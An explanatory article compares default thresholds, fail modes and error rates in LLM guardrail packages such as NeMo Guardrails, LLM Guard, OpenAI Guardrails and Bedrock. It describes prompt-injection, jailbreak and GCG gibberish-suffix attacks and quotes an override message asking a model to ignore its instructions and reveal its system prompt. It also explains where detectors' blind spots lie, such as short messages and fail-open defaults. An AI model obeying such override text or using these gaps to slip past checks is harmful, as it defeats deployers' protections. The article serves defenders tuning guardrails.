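# Default thresholds and settings in LLM guardrail packages

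## What does a guardrail package decide for a deployer who changes nothing?

A guardrail package is a software library that checks the inputs and outputs of an application built on a language model and can block or alter what it finds. Many of its checks look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's, or for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules. An injection can come from the user or from a tool output, the text that a tool such as an email search returns to an AI agent. Other checks look for personal data, abusive language or malicious links.

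A guardrail package's maintainers, the people or companies that write and release it, choose its default settings without having seen the deployer's application. The deployer, the developer or organisation that installs the package in an application, can change most settings. Any setting the deployer doesn't change keeps its default, and some deployers may never revisit the defaults.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python package that runs checks, called rails, at several stages of a conversation, from the user's input to the model's reply (NVIDIA, *Overview*). OpenAI Guardrails replaces the client software an application uses to call a model with a version that checks every call (OpenAI, *Guardrails*). Guardrails AI is a Python framework in which the deployer builds input and output guards from ready-made checks called validators (Guardrails AI, *What is Guardrails?*). LLM Guard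 is a toolkit of about 35 checks called scanners. Protect AI's *LLM Guard* describes it as ready to use "out-of-the-box", but Cankurt's *LLM Guard* lists the project as archived, with its last release in May 2025. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail provides a common interface to guardrail models trained by other organisations (*Introducing any-guardrail*). Prompt Guard is a family of small detectors that packages can load into their checks. The second version comes in two sizes and labels a text benign or malicious (Meta, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*).

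### One message on its way through

Meta also publishes a guardrail package, LlamaFirewall. In the introductory example in Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in New York City. The package passes the message to Prompt Guard, which is the detector, the model or rule inside a check that produces a score. The score is a number for how suspicious the message looks, and the weather question gets 0.0. A second message, which tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and print its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), gets 0.95.

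The check turns a score into a verdict by comparing it with a threshold, the score at which the check flags a message. The verdict is "allow" for the weather question and "block" for the other. The application then acts on the verdict, for example by refusing the request or writing a line in a log.

NVIDIA's *Input Rails* walkthrough describes a bot that answers employees' questions about a company handbook. With no check in place, the bot printed its full prompt when a message asked for a copy. NVIDIA then added a check that gives a language model each incoming message and a list of company rules, and asks whether to block the message. This time the check blocked the request, and the bot replied that it could not respond. The check has no numerical threshold to adjust, so its strictness depends on the wording of the rules and on how the model applies them.

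### Four decisions made in advance

If a deployer changes nothing, the package's defaults determine which checks run, the threshold at which each one flags a message, what happens after a flag, and what happens when a check breaks.

Several packages do very little until the deployer switches something on. NeMo's self-check ran in the handbook example only after NVIDIA listed it in the configuration file. OpenAI's package also reads its checks from a configuration file, which can assign them to run before, during and after the call to the model. The sample file in OpenAI's *Quickstart* filters web addresses and moderates content in the input, and looks for email addresses and phone numbers in the output. A deployer who copied it would have no jailbreak check. Realistically, then, a deployer who "changes nothing" is one who enables a check, often by copying an example, and leaves its other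 settings unchanged.

Maintainers give the threshold quite different values, although it looks more like a technical constant than any other setting does. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* uses a second language model to score each message between 0 and 1 and fails any message above 0.8; a message at exactly 0.8 passes. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* makes the threshold a required field, so it strictly has no default, but the example to copy sets it at 0.7, and the sample result shows a conversation flagged with a score of 0.85. The usage example in Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* sets it at 0.5. For Meta's detector, any-guardrail offers no threshold parameter. According to its page *Prompt Guard 2*, the verdict is whichever of two labels the model gives the higher probability. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which the deployer cannot see or change through the wrapper.

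The effect of a flag varies just as much. In OpenAI's package, a flag raises an exception, an error that stops the request unless the deployer's code catches it. OpenAI's *Tripwires* also documents a setting that suppresses the exception and lets the deployer decide how to respond. LLM Guard's scanner returns a cleaned-up prompt, a verdict and a risk score, and the deployer's code must act on them. Guardrails AI offers several actions. Its *Validator OnFail Actions* gives the example of a model that replies "damn you!" to a user. Depending on the setting, the user receives "you!", nothing, a new attempt by the model, or the original insult, while the package records a note in the log.

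That last option, which the package calls "noop", was the default until version 0.6.0. *Migrating to 0.6.0* explains that Guardrails AI changed the default to raising an exception because "noop" confused new users, who could not tell whether their validators were working. But the documentation for the Prompt Injection Detector still shows "noop" as that validator's default. If the documentation is accurate, a deployer who adds the validator and sets nothing else gets a detector that runs with a threshold of 0.8 but does not block what it detects.

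The remaining default determines what happens when a check cannot run, for example because the model it depends on is offline or the configuration misspells the model's name. A package fails open if it lets the message through, and fails closed if it blocks it. OpenAI's package fails open by default. The request continues, and the check returns the same "not triggered" result that a harmless message would produce. OpenAI calls this behaviour "fail-safe", which may mislead readers, because it keeps the application available but lets the message through without the check. If the deployer turns on strict mode, the package raises an exception instead.

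### Two kinds of error and how to count them

A check flags messages that score at or above its threshold, and any threshold will flag some harmless messages and miss some attacks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the check flags, so it does not depend on the number of attacks. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the check flags.

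Suppose a detector scores ten messages. Three are attacks, with scores of 0.97, 0.81 and 0.34. Seven are harmless, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.62.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Detection rate | Harmless messages flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 0 of 7 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 2 of 7 | 29% |

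Each row is an operating point, meaning the false-positive rate and detection rate that a threshold produces on given traffic. All three rows use the same detector, so two maintainers could ship otherwise identical software with defaults of 0.9 and 0.3, and their deployers would get very different results. No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one attack scores lower than two of the harmless messages.

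The false-positive rate also depends on the traffic. If messages like the harmless one that scored 0.62 are typical of an application's users, its false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 will be well above 14%, even with the same detector. Updating the model that a guardrail runs on can also change the rate while the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this case and counts a guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

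### The accuracy in a paper and the accuracy in the package

The best threshold for those ten messages, which the table omits, is anywhere between 0.62 and 0.81. A threshold of 0.7, for example, catches two attacks and flags no harmless messages, which is better than the result at either 0.5 or 0.9. But finding this range requires all ten scores and knowing which messages were attacks. Researchers know that for their test data, but a deployer installing a package doesn't know it for next month's traffic.

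Research papers routinely use this advantage, often openly. *Gate AI* (2026) describes searching a grid of candidate thresholds. Among the combinations that keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%, the search selects the one with the highest F1 score, which balances the detection rate against the share of flags that are correct. On the ten messages, such a search would select a threshold around 0.7, giving a detection rate of 67% with no false positives. A deployer whose package had a default of 0.5 would get the same detection rate but wrongly block one user in seven.

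Other papers report a figure that does not depend on any particular threshold. The most common is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. The ten messages form 21 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUC is about 0.90. If every score were halved, the order of the messages and the AUC would stay the same, but the highest score would be 0.485, and a check with a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. Because the AUC measures only how well a detector ranks messages, a deployer cannot use it to judge whether the package's threshold is sensible.

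OpenAI tested its jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With the default model, the AUC was 0.928, but the detection rate was zero at a false-positive rate of 1%. At a detection rate of 90%, 96.8% of flags were correct, which implies a false-positive rate of about 3% on an evenly split sample. At a detection rate of 95%, only half of the flags were correct, the same as if the check had flagged every conversation. The most likely explanation for these results is that the model gives its top score to most of the attacks and to about 3% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold can separate these two groups. A deployer might accept 90% detection with 3% false positives, but OpenAI publishes no error rates for its example threshold of 0.7, so it is unknown whether that setting achieves them.

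A detector's catch rate can depend heavily on its threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports a test of fifteen prompt-injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, screened tool outputs from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught nearly three quarters of the injected outputs and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. With the threshold set to hold false positives at 1%, it caught 2.1%. Liu chose the 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs as the test, and notes that this favours the detectors because a real deployment would have to choose in advance. Across all fifteen detectors, false-positive rates at the default ranged from zero to over 90%.

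Even when a paper reports an error rate for a specific threshold, the check may not perform at that rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined public code that had estimated error rates by interpolating between points on the curve. For one simple classifier, the code gave a false-positive rate of 50% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the wrongly flagged messages gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed at least one of the two error rates in all 21 configurations but did not affect the ranking that the AUC measures.

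A deployer therefore needs to know the detection and false-positive rates at the package's default threshold, which maintainers sometimes publish. One of NeMo's jailbreak checks divides a message's length by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text, and flags the message if the result exceeds 89.79. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* reports that, at this default, the check detects 31.19% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's dataset and wrongly flags 7.44% of harmless messages. These rates apply to English prose, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on code and on text in other languages.

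## How do maintainers arrive at a default threshold?

NVIDIA set NeMo's default threshold of 89.79 by dividing length by perplexity for every jailbreak in a collection and taking the mean. A second NeMo rule has a default of 1845.65, which NVIDIA took from a set of 50 attack prompts. LLM Guard's changelog lists what its maintainers changed in each release and sometimes why.

### Length divided by perplexity

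To measure perplexity, NeMo runs a message through gpt2-large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model goes through the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity has a minimum of 1. It is low for predictable text and can reach the thousands for a string of random fragments.

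The first rule flags a message if its length divided by its perplexity is above 89.79, but NVIDIA does not give the unit of length. According to NVIDIA's reference page for the code, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, the function receives the message as a Python string. Python measures the length of a string in characters, so that is almost certainly the unit. If so, some invented messages would score as follows.

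| Message | Characters | Perplexity | Length ÷ perplexity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, formulaic text | 400 | 4 | 100 | Yes |
| A long email in ordinary prose | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| One paragraph of that email | 400 | 20 | 20 | No |
| A one-line harmful request | 80 | 30 | 2.7 | No |
| A request followed by random fragments | 160 | 2,000 | 0.08 | No |

The rule tends to flag text that is long, predictable or both. At a perplexity of 20, it flags anything longer than about 1,800 characters, or roughly 300 words, whatever the subject. It cannot flag a message of fewer than 90 characters, because the perplexity would have to be below 1, which is impossible.

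NVIDIA introduces both rules by saying that jailbreak attempts typically have a higher perplexity. But the first rule divides by perplexity, so a surprising text gets a lower score than a predictable one of the same length. It can catch long, fluent prompts, such as the role-play scripts people write to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

The jailbreaks used to calculate the average came from several datasets, including AdvBench (a research collection of harmful requests), ToxicChat (real conversations with a chatbot) and JailbreakChat (a website where people shared jailbreaks). NVIDIA took harmless prompts from the same datasets and added 1,000 from Dolly-15k, a set of instructions written by employees of the software company Databricks.

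The mean is an odd choice of threshold because a few very high scores, up to 1,380.55, pull it to nearly twice the median jailbreak score of 47.32. Most jailbreaks therefore fall below the threshold, and the rule detects only 31.19% of them. NVIDIA also publishes the quartiles of both groups, which give a rough idea of how other thresholds would have performed on the same data.

| Threshold | What it is | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
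|---|---|---|---|
| 18.78 | Score that a quarter of harmless prompts exceed | 50–75% | 25% |
| 47.32 | Median of the jailbreaks | 50% | 7.44–25% |
| 89.79 | Mean of the jailbreaks (the default) | 31.19% | 7.44% |
| 116.94 | Score that a quarter of jailbreaks exceed | 25% | Below 7.44% |

NVIDIA does not explain why it preferred the mean to the others. The mean is calculated without using either error rate, and it changes with the make-up of the collection. If the collection held 1,000 jailbreaks and someone added ten more with the same score as the highest, the threshold would rise from 89.79 to about 103, and the rule would miss more of the original jailbreaks.

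A very high threshold would not fix the rule either, because the highest score, 3,418.62, belongs to a prompt labelled harmless. NVIDIA inspected the false positives by hand and found some mislabelled examples, so the true false-positive rate is probably a little below 7.44%. It also found many prompts that resembled system prompts, which would be expected to score high because they tend to be long and well written. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering, where users mostly type short messages. The rule would be much less suitable for an application where people paste in contracts or reports.

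### The beginning and end of a message

The second rule targets a different attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated method that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The string usually looks like gibberish. In an example from NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the user asks for a plan to steal from a charity and adds 17 fragments of foreign words, brackets and code. The message is about 160 characters long, so the first rule could flag it only if its perplexity were below 1.8.

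The second rule ignores messages of 20 words or fewer. In longer ones, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately, and flags the message if either is above 1845.65. A single perplexity score for the whole message could easily hide the attack. For example, if the first 180 tokens of a 200-token message have a perplexity of 20 and the last 20 have a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole is only about 35, which would be unremarkable for a harmless message.

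NVIDIA measured the perplexity of 50 prompts made with GCG and set the threshold at the second-lowest value, so the rule catches 49 of the 50 by construction. That 98% is therefore a poor estimate of how well the rule catches other GCG prompts, and a worse one if an attacker knows the rule and searches for a string that reads more naturally. The false-positive rate of 0.04%, or one harmless prompt in 2,500, is better evidence because NVIDIA did not use the harmless prompts to choose the threshold. It is also plausible for English prose, since people rarely begin or end a message with random fragments. As with the first rule, NVIDIA warns about code and other languages.

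NVIDIA's tutorial describes both thresholds as derived from a combination of malicious and benign prompts, but its reference documentation describes the first as a mean over jailbreaks alone and the second as derived from GCG prompts alone. The benign prompts served only to measure false positives afterwards.

Deployers who follow the tutorial also write both numbers into their configuration file. NVIDIA sets the same two values as defaults on the separate server that runs these rules, so these deployers have in effect accepted NVIDIA's thresholds. The tutorial's test is unlikely to make them reconsider. It consists of the charity request, which NeMo blocks, and the question "What can you help me with?", which NeMo allows. At 26 characters and six words, the question is too short for either rule to flag, so the test could not have revealed a false positive.

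### What LLM Guard's maintainers changed

Protect AI's *Changelog* covers LLM Guard from its first release in August 2023 to its last in May 2025. Only one entry records a new default for a threshold. In May 2024, the maintainers raised the threshold of the gibberish check, which looks for meaningless text, to reduce false positives. The entry gives neither the old value nor the new one. The same release let deployers change which of the detector's labels count, because it flagged too much text as "mild gibberish". The detector still sometimes flags valid text, according to Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner*, which suggests that deployers raise the threshold.

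More often, the maintainers cut false positives by narrowing what a check examines. In September 2023, they stopped the personal-data check from treating web addresses as personal data and fixed the malicious-link check, which had been flagging texts in which it had found no link. Later that month, they changed the code check to pick out the code snippets in Markdown-formatted messages. The release that raised the gibberish threshold also reduced false positives in the check that bans code.

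They changed the detector behind the prompt-injection check repeatedly.

| Release | Date | Change | Reason in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.1 | September 2023 | Switch to a model published by JasperLS | Fewer false positives |
| 0.2.4 | October 2023 | Second model added, based on GPTFuzz | None |
| 0.3.1 | November 2023 | Switch to a model published by deepset; one check with a choice of models | None |
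| 0.3.3 | November 2023 | Switch to the maintainers' own model | None |
| 0.3.12 | April 2024 | Switch to version 2 of that model | Better accuracy |

Each switch could have made the existing threshold obsolete. For example, if the old detector gave a harmless message 0.85 and its replacement gives it 0.95, a threshold of 0.92 would now flag the message. None of these entries mentions a new threshold for the check. The maintainers may have changed it anyway, or retested the old value each time and found that it still worked, but the changelog records neither.

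The maintainers did compare the last two models. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the new model classified 95.25% of 20,000 unfamiliar prompts correctly, against 94.8% for the old one. The new model detected 99.74% of injections, and 91.59% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about half of the prompts were harmless and that the new model wrongly flagged roughly 9% of them, compared with about 10% for the old model. The gain is small, although Protect AI presented the new model as a substantial improvement.

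The model card also shows how much the share of wrong flags depends on the test data. It was below one in a thousand on the evaluation set that Protect AI used during training, but about one in twelve on the unfamiliar prompts. A maintainer who looked only at the first result would see no reason to adjust the threshold.

Speed and commercial considerations also affected which detector a deployer got. From April 2024, the version of LLM Guard that runs as a separate web service used lighter models by default, which the maintainers described as faster and slightly less accurate. A deployer who wanted the full models had to undo the change and build the service from source. Protect AI said in *NEW to LLM Guard*, its announcement of the new prompt-injection model, that it would reserve more accurate models for commercial partners.

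### 0.5 in the documentation, 0.92 in the code

The usage example for LLM Guard's prompt-injection check sets the threshold to 0.5, which is not the package's default. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested version 0.3.15 and report a threshold of 0.92. They call it hard-coded, perhaps because that version returned only 0.0 or 1.0 and not the detector's own score. But the example in Protect AI's documentation passes the threshold as a parameter, so 0.92 is more likely the value used when the deployer doesn't set one.

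Two deployers could therefore both believe they had kept the standard settings but have different thresholds. One who copied the example would get 0.5, and one who left the parameter out would get 0.92. The documentation doesn't explain either number. The origin of 0.5 is obvious, since a detector with two labels switches from one to the other at that point, but 0.92 has no comparable explanation and looks like a value someone settled on after trying several.

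Gakh and Bahsi wrote 11,000 prompts designed to make a document-chat application reveal its system prompt, and 1,000 harmless ones. At the default threshold of 0.92, LLM Guard caught 99.9% of the attacks and flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts. Lowering a threshold can never reduce false positives, so at 0.5 the check would have flagged at least as many harmless prompts and caught at most another 0.1% of the attacks. For an application like this one, the 0.5 in the documented example is worse than the default.

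Even 0.92 was probably too low for this model. Gakh and Bahsi loaded it into Vigil, another open-source package, which lets deployers adjust the threshold. At a threshold of 0.98, the model caught 98.6% of the attacks and flagged 5.0% of the harmless prompts. At 0.999, it caught 96.8% and flagged 1.4%. The test covers only one type of attack on one application, so it doesn't establish that 0.999 would be a good default for everyone. But it shows that a small change near the top of the scale can matter with this detector, because so many of its scores are close to 1.

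Gakh and Bahsi chose 0.999 by searching for the threshold with the highest F score, a method that a maintainer could also use. The usual version, F1, gives equal weight to the detection rate and to precision, the share of flags that are correct. Their data had eleven attacks for every harmless prompt, so a check that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 96%. To correct for this, they gave precision eleven times the weight of the detection rate. The choice of weight is still a judgement about how bad each error is, but anyone who disagrees with it can change the weight and repeat the search.

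They also ran the search on Rebuff, a third open-source package. One of Rebuff's checks asks an OpenAI model to rate each message between 0 and 1, and has a default threshold of 0.9. With GPT-4o as the rating model, the default flagged no harmless prompts but caught only 63.8% of the attacks. The search gave a threshold of 0.752, which caught 86.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.1% of the harmless prompts. With the older GPT-3.5, the search gave 0.802, but the check flagged about half of the harmless prompts at both that threshold and the default. Deployers can choose which OpenAI model Rebuff uses, so no single default could have suited every model.

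### Which mistakes maintainers hear about

Complaints may push thresholds upwards. Suppose an application receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 are attacks (a base rate of 0.2%). A check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% blocks about 300 harmless messages and misses two attacks. Up to 300 people have a reason to complain, while the two successful attackers have none. The deployer may not learn of the missed attacks, even if one of them did more damage than all the false alarms together.

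LLM Guard's changelog partly fits this pattern. It mentions false positives for at least six changes but never explicitly mentions missed attacks. NVIDIA's documentation also gives more attention to false positives. NVIDIA inspected the first rule's false positives by hand, but reports no similar inspection of the 69% of jailbreaks that the rule missed. Its advice on adjusting that threshold covers only what happens when a deployer raises it.

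But there is also evidence against the idea. Protect AI received questions and feedback on Slack every day, and many people asked for better jailbreak detection, which is a complaint about missed attacks. The company responded by removing most jailbreaks from the model's training data, because it thought a separate detector should handle them. The changelog also lists fixes to checks that caught too little, such as one that removed only the first occurrence of a banned phrase. The maintainers made these fixes by correcting the code or adding patterns, without changing any threshold.

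The public list of issues, where users report problems to the maintainers, does not settle how they chose the default thresholds. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests*, which runs to mid-2024, lists no title that mentions a threshold or a false positive. The closest is "Poor Metrics when running Prompt Injection Scanner", from early 2024, which could refer to false positives or false negatives. Another user asked how the package calculates its risk score, and a third asked for a prompt-injection model that handles German. Most of the other entries are routine software updates.

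Complaints about false alarms clearly led to some changes, but there is little evidence that they determined the thresholds for detecting attacks. LLM Guard's prompt-injection check flagged 12.7% of harmless prompts in the package's second-to-last release, which would be surprising if complaints had steadily pushed up its threshold. By contrast, Rebuff's default produced no false positives when GPT-4o did the rating, but missed more than a third of the attacks. The one threshold that LLM Guard's maintainers are known to have raised is for the gibberish check, which isn't mainly a defence against attacks.

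### Estimating errors without reading the messages

Maintainers would depend less on complaints if they could measure errors in live traffic, but customers' messages are often confidential. Three Microsoft researchers propose a way around this in *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026). They use a second model, called a correctness model, to predict whether a guardrail's verdict on a message is right. They train it on public examples with known answers, and in normal use it processes customers' messages without any person reading them.

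A stricter version also withholds the text from the correctness model. Software removes personal data and converts the message into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. It then keeps only each number's sign and adds random noise. The correctness model receives the result along with the guardrail's verdict.

The evaluation of this idea used 13 public datasets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless messages. The correctness model was trained on 12 datasets at a time and tested on the one left out, to imitate traffic it had never seen. The three guardrails wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless messages on average, and missed 46% to 59% of the messages they should have flagged.

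The best results came from giving GPT-5.4 ten worked examples and asking it to judge whether each verdict was correct. For Granite Guardian, the weakest of the three guardrails, its judgments were right about 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every verdict was correct. For the other two guardrails, the best versions raised accuracy from 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%. For Qwen3Guard, however, GPT-5.4 did better than that assumption on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on how the researchers chose its instructions and examples.

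This is less impressive than the figures may suggest, because anyone who knows a guardrail's verdict and whether it is right also knows the correct answer. A correctness model that is right 84% of the time therefore amounts to a guardrail with 84% accuracy. Much of the improvement presumably comes from using a more capable model to check the verdict. This can still be worthwhile if that model is too slow or expensive to run on every message before the user gets a reply.

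A maintainer setting a threshold needs to know how often the guardrail is wrong, and CorrectGuard is weak on this point. Several of the correctness models give a probability that a verdict is right, but on unfamiliar datasets even the best model's probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against treating these probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

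The probabilities are more useful for ranking verdicts from most to least trustworthy. With the best rankings, an operator that tolerates errors in up to 10% of the verdicts it accepts could keep the top 24% to 36% of all verdicts and send the rest to a stronger automated evaluator. With the fingerprint version, it could keep only 14% of the verdicts for one guardrail and less than 2% for each of the others.

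An operator of a hosted service could apply this to its own traffic. The maintainers of an open-source package usually can't, because the package runs on deployers' machines and the maintainers never receive the messages. Deployers would have to run the correctness model themselves and send back the results. CorrectGuard also judges verdicts rather than scores, so comparing two thresholds would mean collecting the guardrail's verdicts at both. Even so, it can flag both suspected missed attacks and suspected false alarms, including errors that no user would report.

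## Does the same threshold mean the same thing in two packages?

A threshold of 0.7 usually means different things in two packages, even if both look for prompt injection and report scores between 0 and 1. This is easy to overlook with Any-guardrail. Its page *Types* explains that every guardrail returns the same kind of result, so an application can "swap guardrails without changes". Even if the code stays the same, the threshold probably needs to change with the guardrail.

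The project is stricter about its own test results. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two results are comparable only if they share a dataset, a metric, a test program and a rule for setting the threshold. An F1 score measured at a threshold of 0.5 never appears in the same column as one measured at the best threshold.

### What the number measures

Many detectors are classifiers, models that sort text into a fixed set of labels. A classifier with two labels produces a raw number for each, here a for "attack" and b for "harmless". A function called softmax then turns them into a score:

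score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The score depends only on the gap between a and b. A gap of zero gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 0.85 gives 0.7, and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99. The size of the raw numbers depends on how the developers trained the model, so a score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the message is an attack, even though the scores for the two labels add up to 1. Suppose two classifiers rank all messages in the same order, but the second produces raw numbers twice as large. A message with a gap of 0.6 in the first has a gap of 1.2 in the second, so its scores are 0.65 and 0.77. At a threshold of 0.7, only the second classifier flags it.

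SusFactor, an injection classifier from 0DIN, uses a softmax score with a default threshold of 0.5. In *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, 0DIN warns that most scores are very close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold around 0.5 have almost no effect. A very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which misses many more attacks.

Changing the threshold by the same amount can also affect detectors from the same company differently. NeuralTrust, which sells guardrail models, tested three of its own in July 2026. The table gives the detection rate first and the false-positive rate second.

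| What the detector looks for | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 91.2%, 2.1% | 92.0%, 2.3% | 92.5%, 2.7% |
| Toxic language | 88.6%, 1.5% | 92.1%, 2.4% | 94.5%, 3.4% |
| Injections in web pages, files and tool outputs | 99.4%, 0.5% | 99.8%, 0.6% | 99.8%, 0.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.65 more than doubles the toxicity detector's false positives. The same change makes almost no difference to the third detector, which NeuralTrust tested on held-out examples from the same collection it used for training.

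Some packages set no threshold and choose the most likely label. With two labels, this is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, which is what any-guardrail applies to Prompt Guard 2. The wrapper also returns the probability of the "malicious" label, as *Prompt Guard 2* explains, so a deployer can ignore the verdict and apply a different threshold to that probability in their own code. With three labels, choosing the most likely one no longer corresponds to a fixed threshold. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. If a classifier of that kind gave a message 0.4 for harmless, 0.3 for injection and 0.3 for jailbreak, the most likely label would be "harmless", although the two attack labels add up to 0.6.

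The networking company F5 also offers a Prompt Guard check, but with an adjustable threshold. F5's *Prompt Guard* lists a default of 0.5, while the sample configuration on the same page sets 0.95. The page's example of a detection is a message with a score of 0.64, which the default would flag but the sample configuration would let through.

### Confidence and severity

OpenAI's jailbreak check and Guardrails AI's injection validator instead ask a language model to assess the message, and the model writes a score as part of its answer. No formula connects that score to a probability. OpenAI's check asks for both a verdict and a confidence score, and the model can report high confidence in a wrong verdict.

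Language models may also give only a few of the available scores. In OpenAI's tests with gpt-5-mini as the judge, 83.2% of flags were correct whether the check caught 80%, 90% or 95% of the attacks. As with the default model, the most likely reason is that many conversations received exactly the same score. It therefore matters how a package treats a score equal to its threshold. A softmax classifier will almost never produce exactly 0.8, but a language model might often do so, and Guardrails AI's validator would pass every message with that score.

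The effect of a threshold also depends on the judging model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's check caught no attacks with its default model and every attack with gpt-4.1. Guardrails AI uses gpt-3.5-turbo by default and lets deployers substitute another model, but the default threshold stays at 0.8 whichever model they choose. Gakh and Bahsi's test of Rebuff showed that changing the judging model can greatly change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

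A third kind of score measures how bad the content is. AWS's *Score definitions* describes how Bedrock Guardrails, a hosted service from Amazon's cloud division, gives harmful content and prompt attacks a severity score of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. AWS says the score indicates how strongly the content matches the definition of the harm, not the model's confidence. A mild insult could therefore get a low score even if the model's confidence that it is an insult is very high. If an application blocks scores at or above the threshold, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 have the same effect because no score lies between them.

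For personal data, the same service returns a confidence score instead of a severity score. A deployer who applies a threshold of 0.7 to both scores sets a limit on severity in one case and on certainty in the other.

Any-guardrail converts several such scales to a range from 0 to 1, and the conversions are partly arbitrary. Microsoft's Azure service rates harmful content from 0 to 7, and the wrapper divides the rating by 7, according to *Azure Content Safety*. The deployer still sets the threshold on the original scale, so a threshold of 2 corresponds to a returned score of 0.29. Lakera Guard, another hosted service, reports one of five confidence levels, which the wrapper converts to scores from 0.2 for the least confident to 1.0 for the most, according to *Lakera Guard*. If the deployer turns off the detailed results, the wrapper returns 1.0 for anything flagged, so a message that would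 have scored 0.2 scores 1.0 even though Lakera's assessment is the same.

Some checks have no score to convert. *Taxonomy*, any-guardrail's list of result types, includes guardrails that return only a verdict. The software company DataRobot lets deployers set a comparison for each guardrail, and for NeMo Guardrails the value compared is the word TRUE or FALSE.

A service that returns only a few levels is hard to compare fairly with a detector that has a continuous score, because the service has only a few operating points. NeuralTrust ran its jailbreak detector against Bedrock on 21,600 prompts, half of them harmless. Its detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks and Bedrock caught 74.1%. NeuralTrust reports this lead of 18 percentage points at "matched false-positive rates", but its detector flagged 2.3% of the harmless prompts, or about 250, while Bedrock's rate rounds to zero even at its most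 sensitive setting. NeuralTrust could have raised its own threshold until its rate fell to Bedrock's, but it published no result with a false-positive rate below 2.1%, so the lead at equal rates is unknown. NeuralTrust also built the test around its own categories of attack, which it acknowledges as an advantage.

### Scales and names that run backwards

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, scores prompts from 1 to 99, and a low score means a likely attack. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* lists scores below 20 as a high likelihood of injection and scores of 50 or more as a low one. A deployer who converted "block at 0.7 or above" into "block at 70 or above" would block only messages that look harmless and let every likely attack through.

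Packages also give opposite advice about thresholds. 0DIN warns users not to expect fewer false alarms from a lower threshold. Cloudflare tells deployers to lower the threshold if they find false positives, because low scores are bad on its scale. Low scores are also bad in *LLM judge in Guardrails*, from the software company Cloudera, which blocks any message that a language model grades below the pass mark.

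Named settings can conflict too. In NeuralTrust's published tests, "strict" is the 0.95 threshold, which flags the fewest messages, and "lenient" is 0.65, which flags the most. In the documentation for its product TrustGuard, NeuralTrust uses "Strict" for the setting that flags the most and "Permissive" for the one that flags the fewest. Both uses make sense, because "strict" refers to the evidence needed for a flag in the tests and to the treatment of users in the product. But someone who read the test results and then chose "Strict" in the product would get the most flags when they expected the fewest.

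Check Point, a security company that now publishes Lakera's documentation, numbers its levels from L1 to L4. Its *AI Guardrails* calls L1 "lenient" and L4, the default, "paranoid". In its tests, NeuralTrust also uses L1 for the level with the fewest flags, but calls it "strict".

"High" also means different things in Bedrock and Azure. In Bedrock, a filter strength of "high" blocks content even when the service has only low confidence that it is harmful, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. In Azure, the level is the minimum severity that the filter blocks. Microsoft describes the "medium" setting as filtering content at that level or higher, so "high" lets more through than "medium" does.

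| Product | Setting that flags the most | Setting that flags the fewest |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Strict (below 50) | Conservative (below 20) |
| NeuralTrust, published tests | Lenient, L5 (0.65) | Strict, L1 (0.95) |
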